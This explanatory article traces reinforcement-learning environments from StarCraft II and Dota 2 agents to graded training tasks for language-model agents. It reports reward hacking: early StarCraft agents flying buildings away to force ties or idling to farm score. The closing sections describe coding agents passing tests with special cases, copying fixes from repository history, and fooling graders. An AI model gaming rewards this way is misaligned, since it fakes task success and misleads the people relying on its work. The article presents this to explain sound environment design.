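Vinyals and colleagues used 64 copies with up to 40 steps each. They tried three networks, one adapted from an Atari agent, and trained each 100 times with different settings. Each run lasted 600 million agent steps of eight game steps each, or about 6.8 years of play.

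In the full game, the agents played against StarCraft II's weakest built-in opponent, and none learned to win. With the win-or-loss reward, the most successful agent avoided constant defeat by using a Terran ability to lift its buildings and fly them out of reach until the 30-minute limit produced a tie. With Blizzard's score as the reward, most agents built nothing and let their first workers keep mining, which earned points steadily, whereas random actions would only have interrupted the workers.

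The agents did better on the seven mini-games, which isolate parts of StarCraft II on small maps with their own rewards. The table gives average scores, and the A3C column shows the best of the three networks. The tester worked at DeepMind and played at novice level.

| Mini-game | Random play | A3C | Tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a beacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| Collect mineral shards | 17 | 104 | 133 | 177 |
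| Find and defeat Zerglings | 4 | 49 | 46 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 23 | 96 | 729 | 727 |
| Collect minerals and gas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| Build marines | <1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

A3C matched the tester at moving and at some fights, but fell far behind when it had to carry out a plan. To build marines, the agent must first build workers, then supply depots, then barracks, before it receives any reward. A3C scored lower on this task than the best of many randomly generated, untrained networks, which scored 8.

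### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind had suggested in 2017 that imitating people would help. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of AlphaStar, whose training began with 971,000 replays by players in the top 22 percent. At each step, the network was given what the player had seen and learned to predict the player's action. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84 percent of ranked players.

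The network takes a list of units and an overview map. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, relates the units to one another, and a memory component keeps track of what the agent saw earlier. The network then chooses an action one part at a time:

1. what to do, such as move or build;
2. which units should do it;
3. where the target is;
4. when to look and act next.

The network chooses each part of an action based on the parts it has already chosen. The 2017 agents chose all the parts independently, so they could combine a function with a target that made sense only for a different function. This mattered because there were roughly 10²⁶ possible actions per step. In a test of imitation-trained agents, a basic network never beat the game's Elite opponent. Letting the agent choose when to act next raised its win rate to 7 percent, and a better way of picking units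 raised it to 36 percent. Then adding the transformer raised it to 71 percent, and a way of placing information about units on the map raised it to 87 percent.

The second stage used a reinforcement learning method descended from A3C. The main reward was for winning or losing, but the main agents sometimes also earned rewards for following a build order or producing a set of units and buildings taken from a human game. The agents played against each other, but simple self-play has a weakness in StarCraft because strategies can beat each other in a circle. In the 2011 bot competition, for example, Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19. An agent that trains only against the latest version of itself can go around such a circle forever, forgetting how to beat strategies it has already met.

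DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of earlier agents in a league and matched each learner mainly with the opponents it found hardest. If learner A beats opponent B with probability x, B's weight in the draw is

f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where p sets how strongly the draw favors hard opponents. Take three opponents that A beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time, with p = 2. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. An opponent that A always beats gets no games.

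The main agents trained to beat every player in the league. Other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses. Main exploiters played only against the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Exploiters did not have to be good all-round players, and DeepMind regularly reset them to the imitation-trained network so that they would try something new. Each of the three races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, for a total of 12 agents. Over 44 days, DeepMind added almost 900 frozen copies of these agents to the league.

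Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, and played 16,000 games of StarCraft II at once. An agent's games ran on the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each. The league used 384 TPUs in total and ran 192,000 simultaneous games on around 50,000 processor cores.

### Matches against people

AlphaStar first played professionals in December 2018. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 and then, on December 19, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. According to DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, the league had trained for 14 days, and each agent had experienced up to 200 years of play.

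Conditions favored the agent. It played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and TLO normally plays a different race. It also used the raw interface, so it could see all visible units at once, while a human has to move the camera. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than either player, but its bursts were sometimes faster. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and a prototype trained for seven days lost to MaNa. DeepMind still attributed the ten wins to better decisions, because the camera version became almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rating. In later measurements, an imitation-trained agent beat the Elite opponent in 96 percent of games without the camera restriction and 87 percent with it, which suggests that the interface gave some help.

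The final version, published in *Nature* on October 30, 2019, met most of these objections. It played all three races, used a camera, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on Battle.net against people who had opted into the experiment. Its ratings placed it above 99.8 percent of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the highest league, with every race. In its last 90 games, it won 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races, against opponents Battle.net had selected as about equally strong.

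Thirty games per race is a small sample, but the ratings were high enough that the general conclusion is safe. The anonymous games could not test whether a person who played AlphaStar repeatedly would find a reliable way to beat it. After the final version appeared, MaNa said that a professional could still see some of its weaknesses.

### How much came from the environment

The failed agents of 2017 and AlphaStar played the same game through Blizzard's interface, and the first release already included the raw interface AlphaStar used, so most of the improvement must have come from the method, data and computing power. DeepMind measured some of these contributions by removing parts of AlphaStar in a smaller experiment with one race and one map. The ratings use a scale on which a bot that never acts gets 0.

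| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in opponent, Very Easy | 418 |
| Built-in opponent, Elite | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |

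Without human data, AlphaStar's network and learning algorithm did worse than the weakest built-in opponent, much as A3C had. More training might have helped, since these runs were much shorter than the main one. But DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that, even with the league, AlphaStar would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

The replays are a dataset rather than part of the environment, but they came in the same release, and Blizzard was the only company that had them. The Linux build was similarly important, because DeepMind ran 192,000 games at once, which would hardly have been possible on laptops. The simulator also allowed the critic to see both players' observations during training, which is impossible in an ordinary match, while the policy saw only its own. In a test against fixed opponents, the agent won 82 percent of its games when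 the critic had this extra information and 22 percent when it did not.

The feature layers contributed less than their prominence in the release suggested. The partners had developed them so that agents could learn from something like a picture, but AlphaStar relied mainly on a list of units, the kind of information BWAPI had provided since 2009.

### Patches, replays and later use

Blizzard kept changing StarCraft II while researchers were using it. A replay stores only the players' commands, so a program has to rerun the game in a matching version to see what happened. Blizzard warned at the release that patches might change the replay format. AlphaStar learned from replays of versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 but played its final games on 4.9.3. Blizzard also changed the set of competition maps a few weeks before those games. DeepMind had the agent play on the four maps that remained rather than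 retraining it.

Game versions also limit how much data researchers can use. About 20 million replays were public by 2023, but Mathieu and colleagues kept only versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.2, which left nearly 5 million. Removing games by weaker players reduced this to 1.4 million. These covered two sets of balance rules, but the differences were small enough to ignore. Their best agents, trained only on these replays, beat AlphaStar's published imitation agent 90 percent of the time.

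Results from different versions of StarCraft II are not always comparable. WhiRL's *SMAC*, a widely used set of combat tasks built on PySC2, includes a warning about this because the original paper used version 4.6.2 and later users often have 4.10.

The headless build has fallen behind the retail game. A bug report by jaens (2019), *Headless Linux version broken on "develop" branch*, shows that bot developers were already waiting in June 2019 for Blizzard to update it. The Linux downloads on the interface's project page, Blizzard's *StarCraft II Client*, stop at version 4.10, while the retail game had reached 5.0.14 by 2025, the version used in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025). PySC2's code did not change between July 2024 and August 2025, according to a project record for DeepMind's *StarCraft II Learning Environment* (2017). Volunteers fill some of the gaps, and one of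 them repackaged Blizzard's protocol files for current versions of Python as PyPI's *py-s2client-proto*.

Researchers still use both branches. *StarCraft+* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, runs on the old Linux build because that build is fast without graphics. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), which tests language models as players, turns the raw interface's data into text and requires a Windows or Mac copy of the game. *SC2Tools* (2025) extracts data from replays using Blizzard's published file format.

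The newest use of the interface replaces the trained game-playing network with a program written by a coding agent. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents the raw interface, a description of the game and an empty file. Each agent experimented with the game on its own and wrote a program, which then played 16 games on unseen maps and starting conditions without further help from the language model. At Elite level, programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 12, 16 and 16 games in three sessions. Against the strongest built-in opponent, which cheats, Astra's programs won 16, 5 and 12, while those by Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 won none.

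These opponents are much weaker than a Grandmaster, and their fixed rules make them easy to exploit, so the results are not comparable with AlphaStar's. But they show that a program can now be written for a game that A3C never won. Changing versions still caused problems. When Huang and Xiao replayed 272 of the recorded test games, 20 ended differently, which they attributed to differences between builds of the engine. All 16 games they checked with identical builds ended the same way.

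## Dota 2: an environment rebuilt while the agent trained

While Blizzard was preparing its official interface to StarCraft II, OpenAI started work on Dota 2, a team game that Valve released in 2013. OpenAI did not have the source code, so its engineers had to connect to the game from outside. Two people began in late December 2016, and about two months later a program was learning in a first version of the environment. OpenAI kept changing the environment for another two years, and its best agent was training in it for much of that time. In April 2019 that agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions.

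Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk toward the enemy base. Players earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the other base. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings.

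A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the game's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which Valve had developed for over a decade.

### Choosing a game that programs could reach

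OpenAI chose Dota 2 partly because it ran on Linux and had a programming interface. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recalls going down the list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch. League of Legends came first but lacked both features, and Dota 2 was the first game on the list that had them. Its interface used the scripting language Lua and was meant for people who wanted to modify the game.

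The team made its choice in November 2016. A month later, by coincidence, Valve added a second Lua interface specifically for bots, which PCGamesN (2016) covered on December 11. Valve invited programmers to upload bots for other people to play against.

The new interface provided much of what BWAPI's developers had to reverse-engineer. A script could give orders and read the state of visible units, but it could not access parts of the map its team couldn't see. However, these scripts ran inside the game, while OpenAI's learning programs were written in Python and ran on other computers.

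### Turning the game into an environment

The team first had to get Dota 2 running on a server. On cloud machines with graphics cards, the game stopped with an obscure error message. It ran on Brockman's desktop computer, but only while the monitor was plugged in. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the team configured the cloud machines to simulate an attached monitor. To run the game without graphics cards, the team wrote a layer of code that ignored nearly all of the game's drawing commands.

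Valve patched the game constantly, and its distribution service, Steam, worked offline for only two weeks at a time, so Brockman automated the installation. The game took up 17 gigabytes, and OpenAI's storage system accepted pieces of at most 5 gigabytes, so the installer also had to split the files and reassemble them. It produced a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. OpenAI could start many isolated copies of the container on one machine.

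The connection itself imitates the `step` function of OpenAI Gym. Berner and colleagues describe two processes that wait for each other:

1. The learning program calls `step` with an action. The call goes over the network to a small server that OpenAI loaded into the running game.
2. The server passes the action toward a Lua script in the game and keeps the caller waiting for an observation.
3. Meanwhile, the game engine runs the Lua script. The script sends the visible state of the game to the server and holds the game until an action arrives.
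4. The server makes the exchange. The script gets the action and carries it out, and the learning program gets the state as its observation.

Valve's interface had no way to load such a server. Brockman, in *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, mentions breaking out of the game's sandbox, the restrictions that keep Lua scripts from reaching anything outside the game. To limit traffic, the game sent only what had changed since the previous step, and a Python library reassembled the full state. Collecting the state was slow at first because the script had to get it piece by piece through Valve's interface. Valve later added a method that gathered all the visible state at once.

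While Brockman built this connection, Rafał Józefowicz spent about three months writing a bot in Lua by hand. The team needed an opponent to measure learning agents against, and they needed to find out how each function in Valve's interface behaved. Brockman translated the bot into Python function by function, without trying to understand its strategy. When he finished, only the calls to the game were still missing, which gave him an exact list of what the connection had to support.

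Jakub Pachocki then built a learning agent in one or two weeks, and it beat the scripted bot. OpenAI dates its first reinforcement learning result to March 1, 2017, when a hero learned to attack a scripted opponent while keeping its distance. If Brockman and Józefowicz both worked full time until then, the first usable version took about four person-months, roughly half of them on the scripted bot. The connection still needed work, and Brockman describes it as stable only by July. An outside programmer later published a similar connection, DotaService, on the Python package index PyPI.

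### Observations, actions and scripts

At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers. Just over half of them, 8,505, were set aside for units. The observation had room for 189 units, with 45 numbers for each, including its position, recent health and whether it was attacking. The rest covered things such as items, abilities, nearby terrain and the time until the next creeps appeared.

The team had to select and encode what the agent observed, and omissions affected how it played. Until mid-2018, the observations left out areas where projectiles were raining down, which a human can see on the screen. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent learned to walk out of such an area when its health fell, but did not learn to avoid walking in.

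OpenAI gave the agent numbers describing the state of the game instead of the picture on the screen, which DeepMind had used with Atari. It wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and it estimated that rendering every training game would take thousands of GPUs. Receiving numbers gave the agent an advantage because it got all its information at once, while a human has to move the camera and click on units. The final version of the agent reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people in laboratory tests.

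The agent built each action from up to four parts:

- a primary action, such as moving, attacking or using an item (up to 30 choices);
- a delay of zero to three frames (4 choices);
- a target unit (189 choices);
- a position on a 9-by-9 grid around a unit (81 choices).

Multiplying these gives 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, but most make no sense at any given moment. Hand-written filters removed unavailable actions, such as a spell that was still recharging or an attack with no target nearby. In the games against the world champions, an average of 8,000 to 80,000 combinations remained, depending on the hero. The team also gave the teleport spell its own output for choosing a target. Players rarely use the spell, so a shared output would have learned mainly to choose targets for ordinary fights.

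Scripts alone bought items, chose which ones to keep ready, set the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. Scripts had controlled much more at the start of the project, and the team handed decisions over to the agent one at a time. Each transfer took engineering work and could destabilize learning. Once the agent had beaten the best human players, OpenAI saw no need to remove the remaining scripts.

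### Working out the reward

A game has only one result for some 20,000 actions, so OpenAI also rewarded intermediate events. Team members who knew the game chose the events and amounts at the start and adjusted them only slightly afterward. The full table has 21 entries, including these:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
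| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | the hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero |
| Dying | −1 | the hero |

The reward for a kill is negative because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that it would otherwise count too heavily.

The program then adjusted these amounts in three ways. Heroes become stronger and collect more rewards as a game goes on, so it multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the time in minutes. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two teams could not both gain by cooperating. Finally, it shared some of the reward within the team:

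r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where ρ is the hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. OpenAI called τ "team spirit". At 0 each hero keeps its own rewards, and at 1 the team divides everything equally.

In an invented game with τ = 0.3, only three events are rewarded. At 10 minutes, a hero kills an opponent and gains 300 gold and 200 experience points. At 20 minutes, the hero's team destroys an outer tower, and at 30 minutes the team wins.

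The kill gives the hero 300 × 0.006 + 200 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 1.6 points and gives the victim −1. After 10 minutes the time factor is 0.6, so these become 0.96 and −0.6. The opposing team's average is −0.12, and subtracting it adds 0.12 to the score of everyone on the killer's team. The killer now has 1.08, each teammate has 0.12, and their average is 0.312. With sharing, the killer receives 0.7 × 1.08 + 0.3 × 0.312 ≈ 0.85, and each teammate receives 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.312 ≈ 0.18. The tower is worth 2.25 × 0.6² = 0.81 to each of them.

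| Event | Killer | Each teammate | Victim | Each other opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill, 10 minutes | 0.85 | 0.18 | −0.65 | −0.23 |
| Tower, 20 minutes | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Win, 30 minutes | 5.00 | 5.00 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| Total | 6.66 | 5.99 | −6.46 | −6.04 |

The win dominates these totals, but early in the game discounting reduces its value to almost nothing. With γ = 0.9993, one of the values OpenAI used, a reward 20 minutes away counts for only about 0.2 percent of its full value, so at the time of the kill the win is worth about 0.01 points, far less than the kill. OpenAI gradually raised γ during training, and at the highest setting the same win would be worth about 1.2 points.

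In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed all rewards except the one for winning or losing and set γ even higher. The agent still reached the modest level of consistently beating a scripted bot, but it needed far more practice. The table of rewards therefore saved a great deal of computing.

Mistakes in the task layer were easy to miss. The code that trained the first agents to beat amateur teams in 2018 had a bug that heavily penalized them for reaching level 25.

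### An engine running at half speed

OpenAI trained its agent with PPO on a system called Rapid, in which CPUs ran the games, one group of GPUs computed the actions, and another group updated the network. Five copies of the same network controlled the five heroes. The agent played 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions.

Each game ran at half normal speed, whereas one copy of StarCraft II could run at least nine times faster than real time. Running at half speed let OpenAI fit slightly more than twice as many games on its machines, so it collected more experience in total. OpenAI (2019) reports an average of 250 years of play per day of training, which at half speed requires about 180,000 games at once.

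Running the games on ordinary processors took about 30 percent of the training budget, choosing actions another 30 percent, updating the network 30 percent, and everything else 10 percent. The game engine ran on to the next observation while the network was still choosing an action, so that neither had to wait for the other. Each action was therefore based on the observation before the latest one.

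The training data also had to be fresh. In an early version, each machine played a whole game before sending in its data. By then the data could be hours old, and updates from it were often useless or harmful. OpenAI switched to sending about 30 seconds of play at a time. Using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could double the time needed to reach a given level. OpenAI Five therefore needed a constant supply of new games, and it depended much more on the environment's throughput than DQN, which had learned from a large store of old frames.

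### From one hero to five

OpenAI began with one-against-one games, a simpler format that appears in some tournaments.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8, 2017 | One-hero agent first beats a semi-professional tester |
| August 11, 2017 | One-hero agent beats former world champion Dendi 2–0 on stage |
| April 23, 2018 | Five-hero agent first beats OpenAI's scripted bot |
| June 30, 2018 | OpenAI Five's main training run begins |
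| August 5, 2018 | It beats a team of mostly former professionals 2–1 |
| August 22–23, 2018 | It loses to two professional teams |
| April 13, 2019 | It beats OG, the world champions, 2–0 |
| April 18–21, 2019 | It plays the public |
| April 22, 2019 | The training run ends |

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced a match that took place less than eight months after work began. Four days before the match, a professional called Pajkatt beat the agent by buying a magic wand early. OpenAI's list of item combinations for training games did not include an early wand, so the agent had never trained against this tactic. The team added it to the list and continued training. At an event that week, players played more than 1,000 games against the agent, trying to beat it by any means, and found three more weaknesses. They exploited one by luring dozens of creeps into chasing them around the map until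 the agent's tower fell.

The five-hero agent's early wins came under easier rules. In the match of August 5, 2018, which OpenAI (2018) described the next day, every hero had a private courier that nobody could kill, so heroes received a constant supply of healing items and could keep attacking. Normal Dota 2 gives each team a single courier that can die. OpenAI switched to the normal rule less than a week before the August losses, but said in *The International 2018* (2018) that it did not think the change had caused them. At about the same time, it removed some observations labeled "cheating" in its own records.

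By April 2019 the agent had trained with eight times as much computing as the August 2018 version. OpenAI had expected a game this long to require new kinds of algorithm and was surprised that running PPO on a larger scale was enough. The version that played OG won 99.9 percent of its games against the August version, but this overstates the improvement because both played under the latest rules, which the older version had never trained on.

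In the match against OG, players could still choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and neither side could use items that let a player control several units at once. Two games were also too few to show whether people could learn to beat the agent, so OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent. In 3,140 of these wins the humans had abandoned the game, often because they were losing but sometimes perhaps because they lost their connection. Excluding these, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 percent. GamesBeat reported that one team won ten games in a row, so the agent probably still had weaknesses that a team could exploit repeatedly.

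### Who did the work

The paper has 25 authors and describes what each contributed. Brockman and Józefowicz started the project. Sixteen people developed the one-on-one system, including the first agent and the connection to the game. Fourteen, including five of those sixteen, developed and trained OpenAI Five. Pachocki and Szymon Sidor directed the research throughout and wrote the first version of Rapid.

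These groups overlap and the statement gives no hours, so it does not show how much labor went into the environment alone. In November 2017, when the team had about ten people, Sidor estimated that machine learning science had taken perhaps a few person-weeks and that almost everything else was engineering. That included work on both the training system and the environment.

### Surgery

OpenAI Five trained for about ten months while its environment changed. Valve updated the game about every two weeks, and the team kept adding heroes, items, observations and actions. A neural network accepts inputs of a fixed size, so adding an observation makes the old network unusable without modification. Researchers usually restart training from scratch after such a change. OpenAI instead used a method it called surgery, which altered the trained network to fit the new environment but play as before.

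A new observation is the simplest case. Suppose one unit in the first layer of a network computes

y = 0.5 × health − 0.2 × distance.

With a health of 0.8 and a distance of 0.5, y is 0.3. To add the time until the next creeps appear, the program gives it a weight of 0:

y = 0.5 × health − 0.2 × distance + 0 × time.

The result is still 0.3 whatever the time is, so the agent behaves exactly as it did before. If the time is useful, training moves the weight away from 0.

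The program enlarges an inner layer by giving the new units random incoming weights, so that they differ from one another, and outgoing weights of 0, so that they do not affect the next layer at first. This did not work for the LSTM, the network's memory, because its units feed back into each other. When OpenAI enlarged the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018, it gave the new connections small random weights, choosing the largest values that did not noticeably weaken the agent. The change increased the whole network from 44 million to 157 million parameters.

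OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. In Dota 2, a player can pay to bring a dead hero back immediately, which is called buyback. A script originally decided when to do this, and when OpenAI first gave the decision to the network, it chose badly. The agent then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The team instead gave the network control of buyback in a few training games and slowly increased the share to 100 percent, going back whenever the agent's rating fell.

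Surgery could not easily remove anything, so obsolete observations stayed in the network and the program fed them constant values. After each surgery, the team paused the agent's learning for several hours while new games replaced the old data.

Berner and colleagues report more than twenty successful operations and many failed ones. Their table lists 15 dates, several with more than one change. The operations also make it hard to say when the agent's training began. OpenAI wrote in August 2018 that some of the agent's parameters had been training since June 9, three weeks before the start date in the paper. The last major change came on April 5, 2019, when the team moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. Training a new network would have taken much longer.

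### Training again from the beginning

After the public games, the team trained a second agent from random weights, using only the final environment and network design. This run, called Rerun, lasted from May 18 to July 12, 2019.

| | OpenAI Five, up to the OG match | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | about 10 months | about 2 months |
| Computing for network updates, in petaflop/s-days | 770 | 150 |

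A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Rerun used about a fifth of the original computing, yet it won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it. Surgery had kept the original agent playing well through every change, but that agent had leveled off below the skill Rerun reached by training from scratch.

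The changing environment explains only part of the difference of about eight months between the lengths of the two runs. Rerun started with the full-sized network and with training settings the team had found by experiment during the first run. The original run was also training for only 180 days of its total length, because the team often had to restart it or return to an earlier version.

Restarting training after every change would have taken longer. Twenty restarts of two months each add up to 40 months, although Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they would have made fewer changes in that case.

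The team needed a strong agent to test whether some items and observations worked, because these matter only in games between strong players. It therefore could not have finished the environment before training the agent. Surgery let the team work on both at the same time.

The order of the changes mattered at least once. The Divine Rapier is an item that drops when its owner dies, and opponents can pick it up. In the original run, the team added it in November 2018, after raising team spirit to 1, and it did no apparent harm. When a new run included the item from the start, the agents got worse as they began to use it and improved again only when the team banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too unpredictable for agents that still kept much of their own reward instead of sharing it with teammates.

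## Training environments for language-model agents

Unlike OpenAI's Dota 2 agents, which started with random weights, a language model begins reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge from learning to predict enormous amounts of text. Laboratories then use reinforcement learning to improve the model at tasks that a program can grade. OpenAI did this with math and coding problems for its reasoning model o1, and laboratories have since trained agents to repair software, fill in spreadsheets and search websites. Dozens of companies now sell environments for training these agents.

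Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment startups and AI laboratories and published the results with the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Most of the market for training environments operates in private, and many of the people who discuss it in public have something to sell.

### Prompt, tools and grader

An episode starts with a prompt that tells the model what to achieve. The model acts by using tools, which are commands for actions such as running code, clicking a button or searching documents. After each command the environment returns a result, and the model decides what to do next. At the end a grader scores the attempt. It may run a set of tests, compare the answer with a stored one, or have another language model apply a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria.

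Training environments for language-model agents have the same three parts as game environments. The engine is the software the agent works on, the tools are the interface, and the task layer consists of the prompt, starting state and grader. Developers often put the engine in a container, as OpenAI did with Dota 2. People in the industry often use "environment" to mean only the engine and tools, and count the tasks separately. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task because setting up another repository takes fairly little work.

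### Repairing a program

Most repair tasks follow SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark made from problems that users reported on GitHub and the pull requests (proposed changes) that developers wrote to fix them.

In an invented example, a small date library treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100. It therefore gives February 2000 only 28 days. A user reports the fault. A developer adds the missing rule, that years divisible by 400 are leap years, and a test for February 2000. Someone who wants to turn this into a task would proceed as follows:

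1. Take a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix, and build a container with the right version of Python and the libraries the code needs.
2. Add only the new test and run it. It must fail, or it doesn't detect the fault.
3. Add the developer's fix and run all the tests. They must all pass.
4. Take out the fix and the new test, and use the user's report as the prompt.

The agent reads the files, edits them and runs the code as often as it likes. When it stops, the grader puts the new test back and runs the whole set. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the new test passes and no older test has broken, and 0 otherwise. Four attempts might end like this:

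| What the agent changed | Feb. 2000 | Feb. 1900 | Feb. 2024 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added the rule for years divisible by 400 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 1 |
| Made every year divisible by 4 a leap year | 29 | 29 (wrong) | 29 | 0 |
| Made the function return 29 for February 2000 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 1 |
| Nothing | 28 (wrong) | 28 | 29 | 0 |

The third attempt earns the full reward although the library is still wrong about the year 2400. Real tasks have similar gaps. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a task in which the user asked for a check of a full identification code, but the test accepts its first seven characters.

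### Searching a copied website

Barber and Denain describe a copy of the rental site Airbnb in which an agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates. Suppose the dates cover three nights and the copy's database contains four listings:

| Listing | Bedrooms | Price per night | Cleaning fee | Free on all three nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | $90 | $0 | no |
| B | 1 | $95 | $0 | yes |
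| C | 2 | $105 | $60 | yes |
| D | 2 | $120 | $0 | yes |

The agent can receive a structured list of the page's text, buttons and fields instead of a picture of the page. It types the city and dates into the search fields, sets the filter to two bedrooms, and opens the two remaining listings, C and D. C costs 3 × $105 + $60 = $375 and D costs 3 × $120 = $360, so the agent answers D. This matches the stored answer, so the grader gives a reward of 1.

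Even a task this small can have flaws. C is a reasonable answer if the prompt asks for the "cheapest" listing without mentioning the total price, and it is the correct answer if the copy leaves out the cleaning fee. An agent that picks C or D at random is right half the time, so the task writer should add more listings that fit.

A copy of a website gives every attempt the same starting state, whereas prices and bookings on the real site keep changing. Companies may also keep agents off their real sites. Amazon blocks most agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

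### Why a task needs both successes and failures

Many laboratories train language models with GRPO, a relative of PPO. PPO usually relies on a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

Â = (r − r̄) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. In the leap-year example the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so r̄ and s are both 0.5. The two rewarded attempts have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1. Training makes the choices in the rewarded attempts more likely, and it strengthens the special case for the year 2000 as much as the proper rule.

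If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every r equals r̄ and every advantage is zero. The network doesn't change, but the laboratory has still paid for the attempts. Agents in OpenAI's Universe had a similar problem with web tasks on which they almost never earned a reward.

A hard task can still be useful if the group of attempts is large enough. If the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 28 percent in a group of 16 attempts, 73 percent in a group of 64, and 92 percent in a group of 128. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells environments and expert labor, prefers one or two successes in 16 attempts, according to Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

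The right task difficulty changes as the model learns. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model never solves at first, because it may solve them later, and dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 percent. But a task that no model solves may be impossible, and ruling that out requires a person to solve it without seeing the answer.

### Graders that agents can fool

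Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, as the Atari agents did when they collected points and ignored the game. A coding agent might look up the solution online, or find the developer's fix in the repository's later history if the environment's builder forgot to remove it. Fu and colleagues discarded every recorded attempt that used a command for downloading newer versions of the code.

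One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. The builder has to run a model on the task, read what it did to earn its reward, close any loophole it used and run it again. These rounds have to be done in sequence, because a new loophole may show up only after the old one is closed, but different people can repair different tasks at the same time.

Tests also can't distinguish a well-designed repair from a clumsy one that works. Rubrics can cover such differences but introduce their own errors. Mercor checks a rubric by scoring about ten attempts and having reviewers and AI agents look for scores that don't match the quality of the work. Foody says a model can't write a reliable rubric for its own mistakes, because perhaps half the criteria would be wrong. He has a financial interest in this claim, since Mercor makes its money from human experts.

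Copied applications can be poor too. A laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many are useless because people let an AI write a website and don't fix its bugs. Brian Zhan, an investor, argues in *The RL Environment Land Grab* that any environment made by people can be gamed, so the lasting reward signals will come from real measurements, such as laboratory experiments on new materials. Relying on such measurements would bring back much of the delay and expense that simulators were meant to avoid.

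### What environments cost

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

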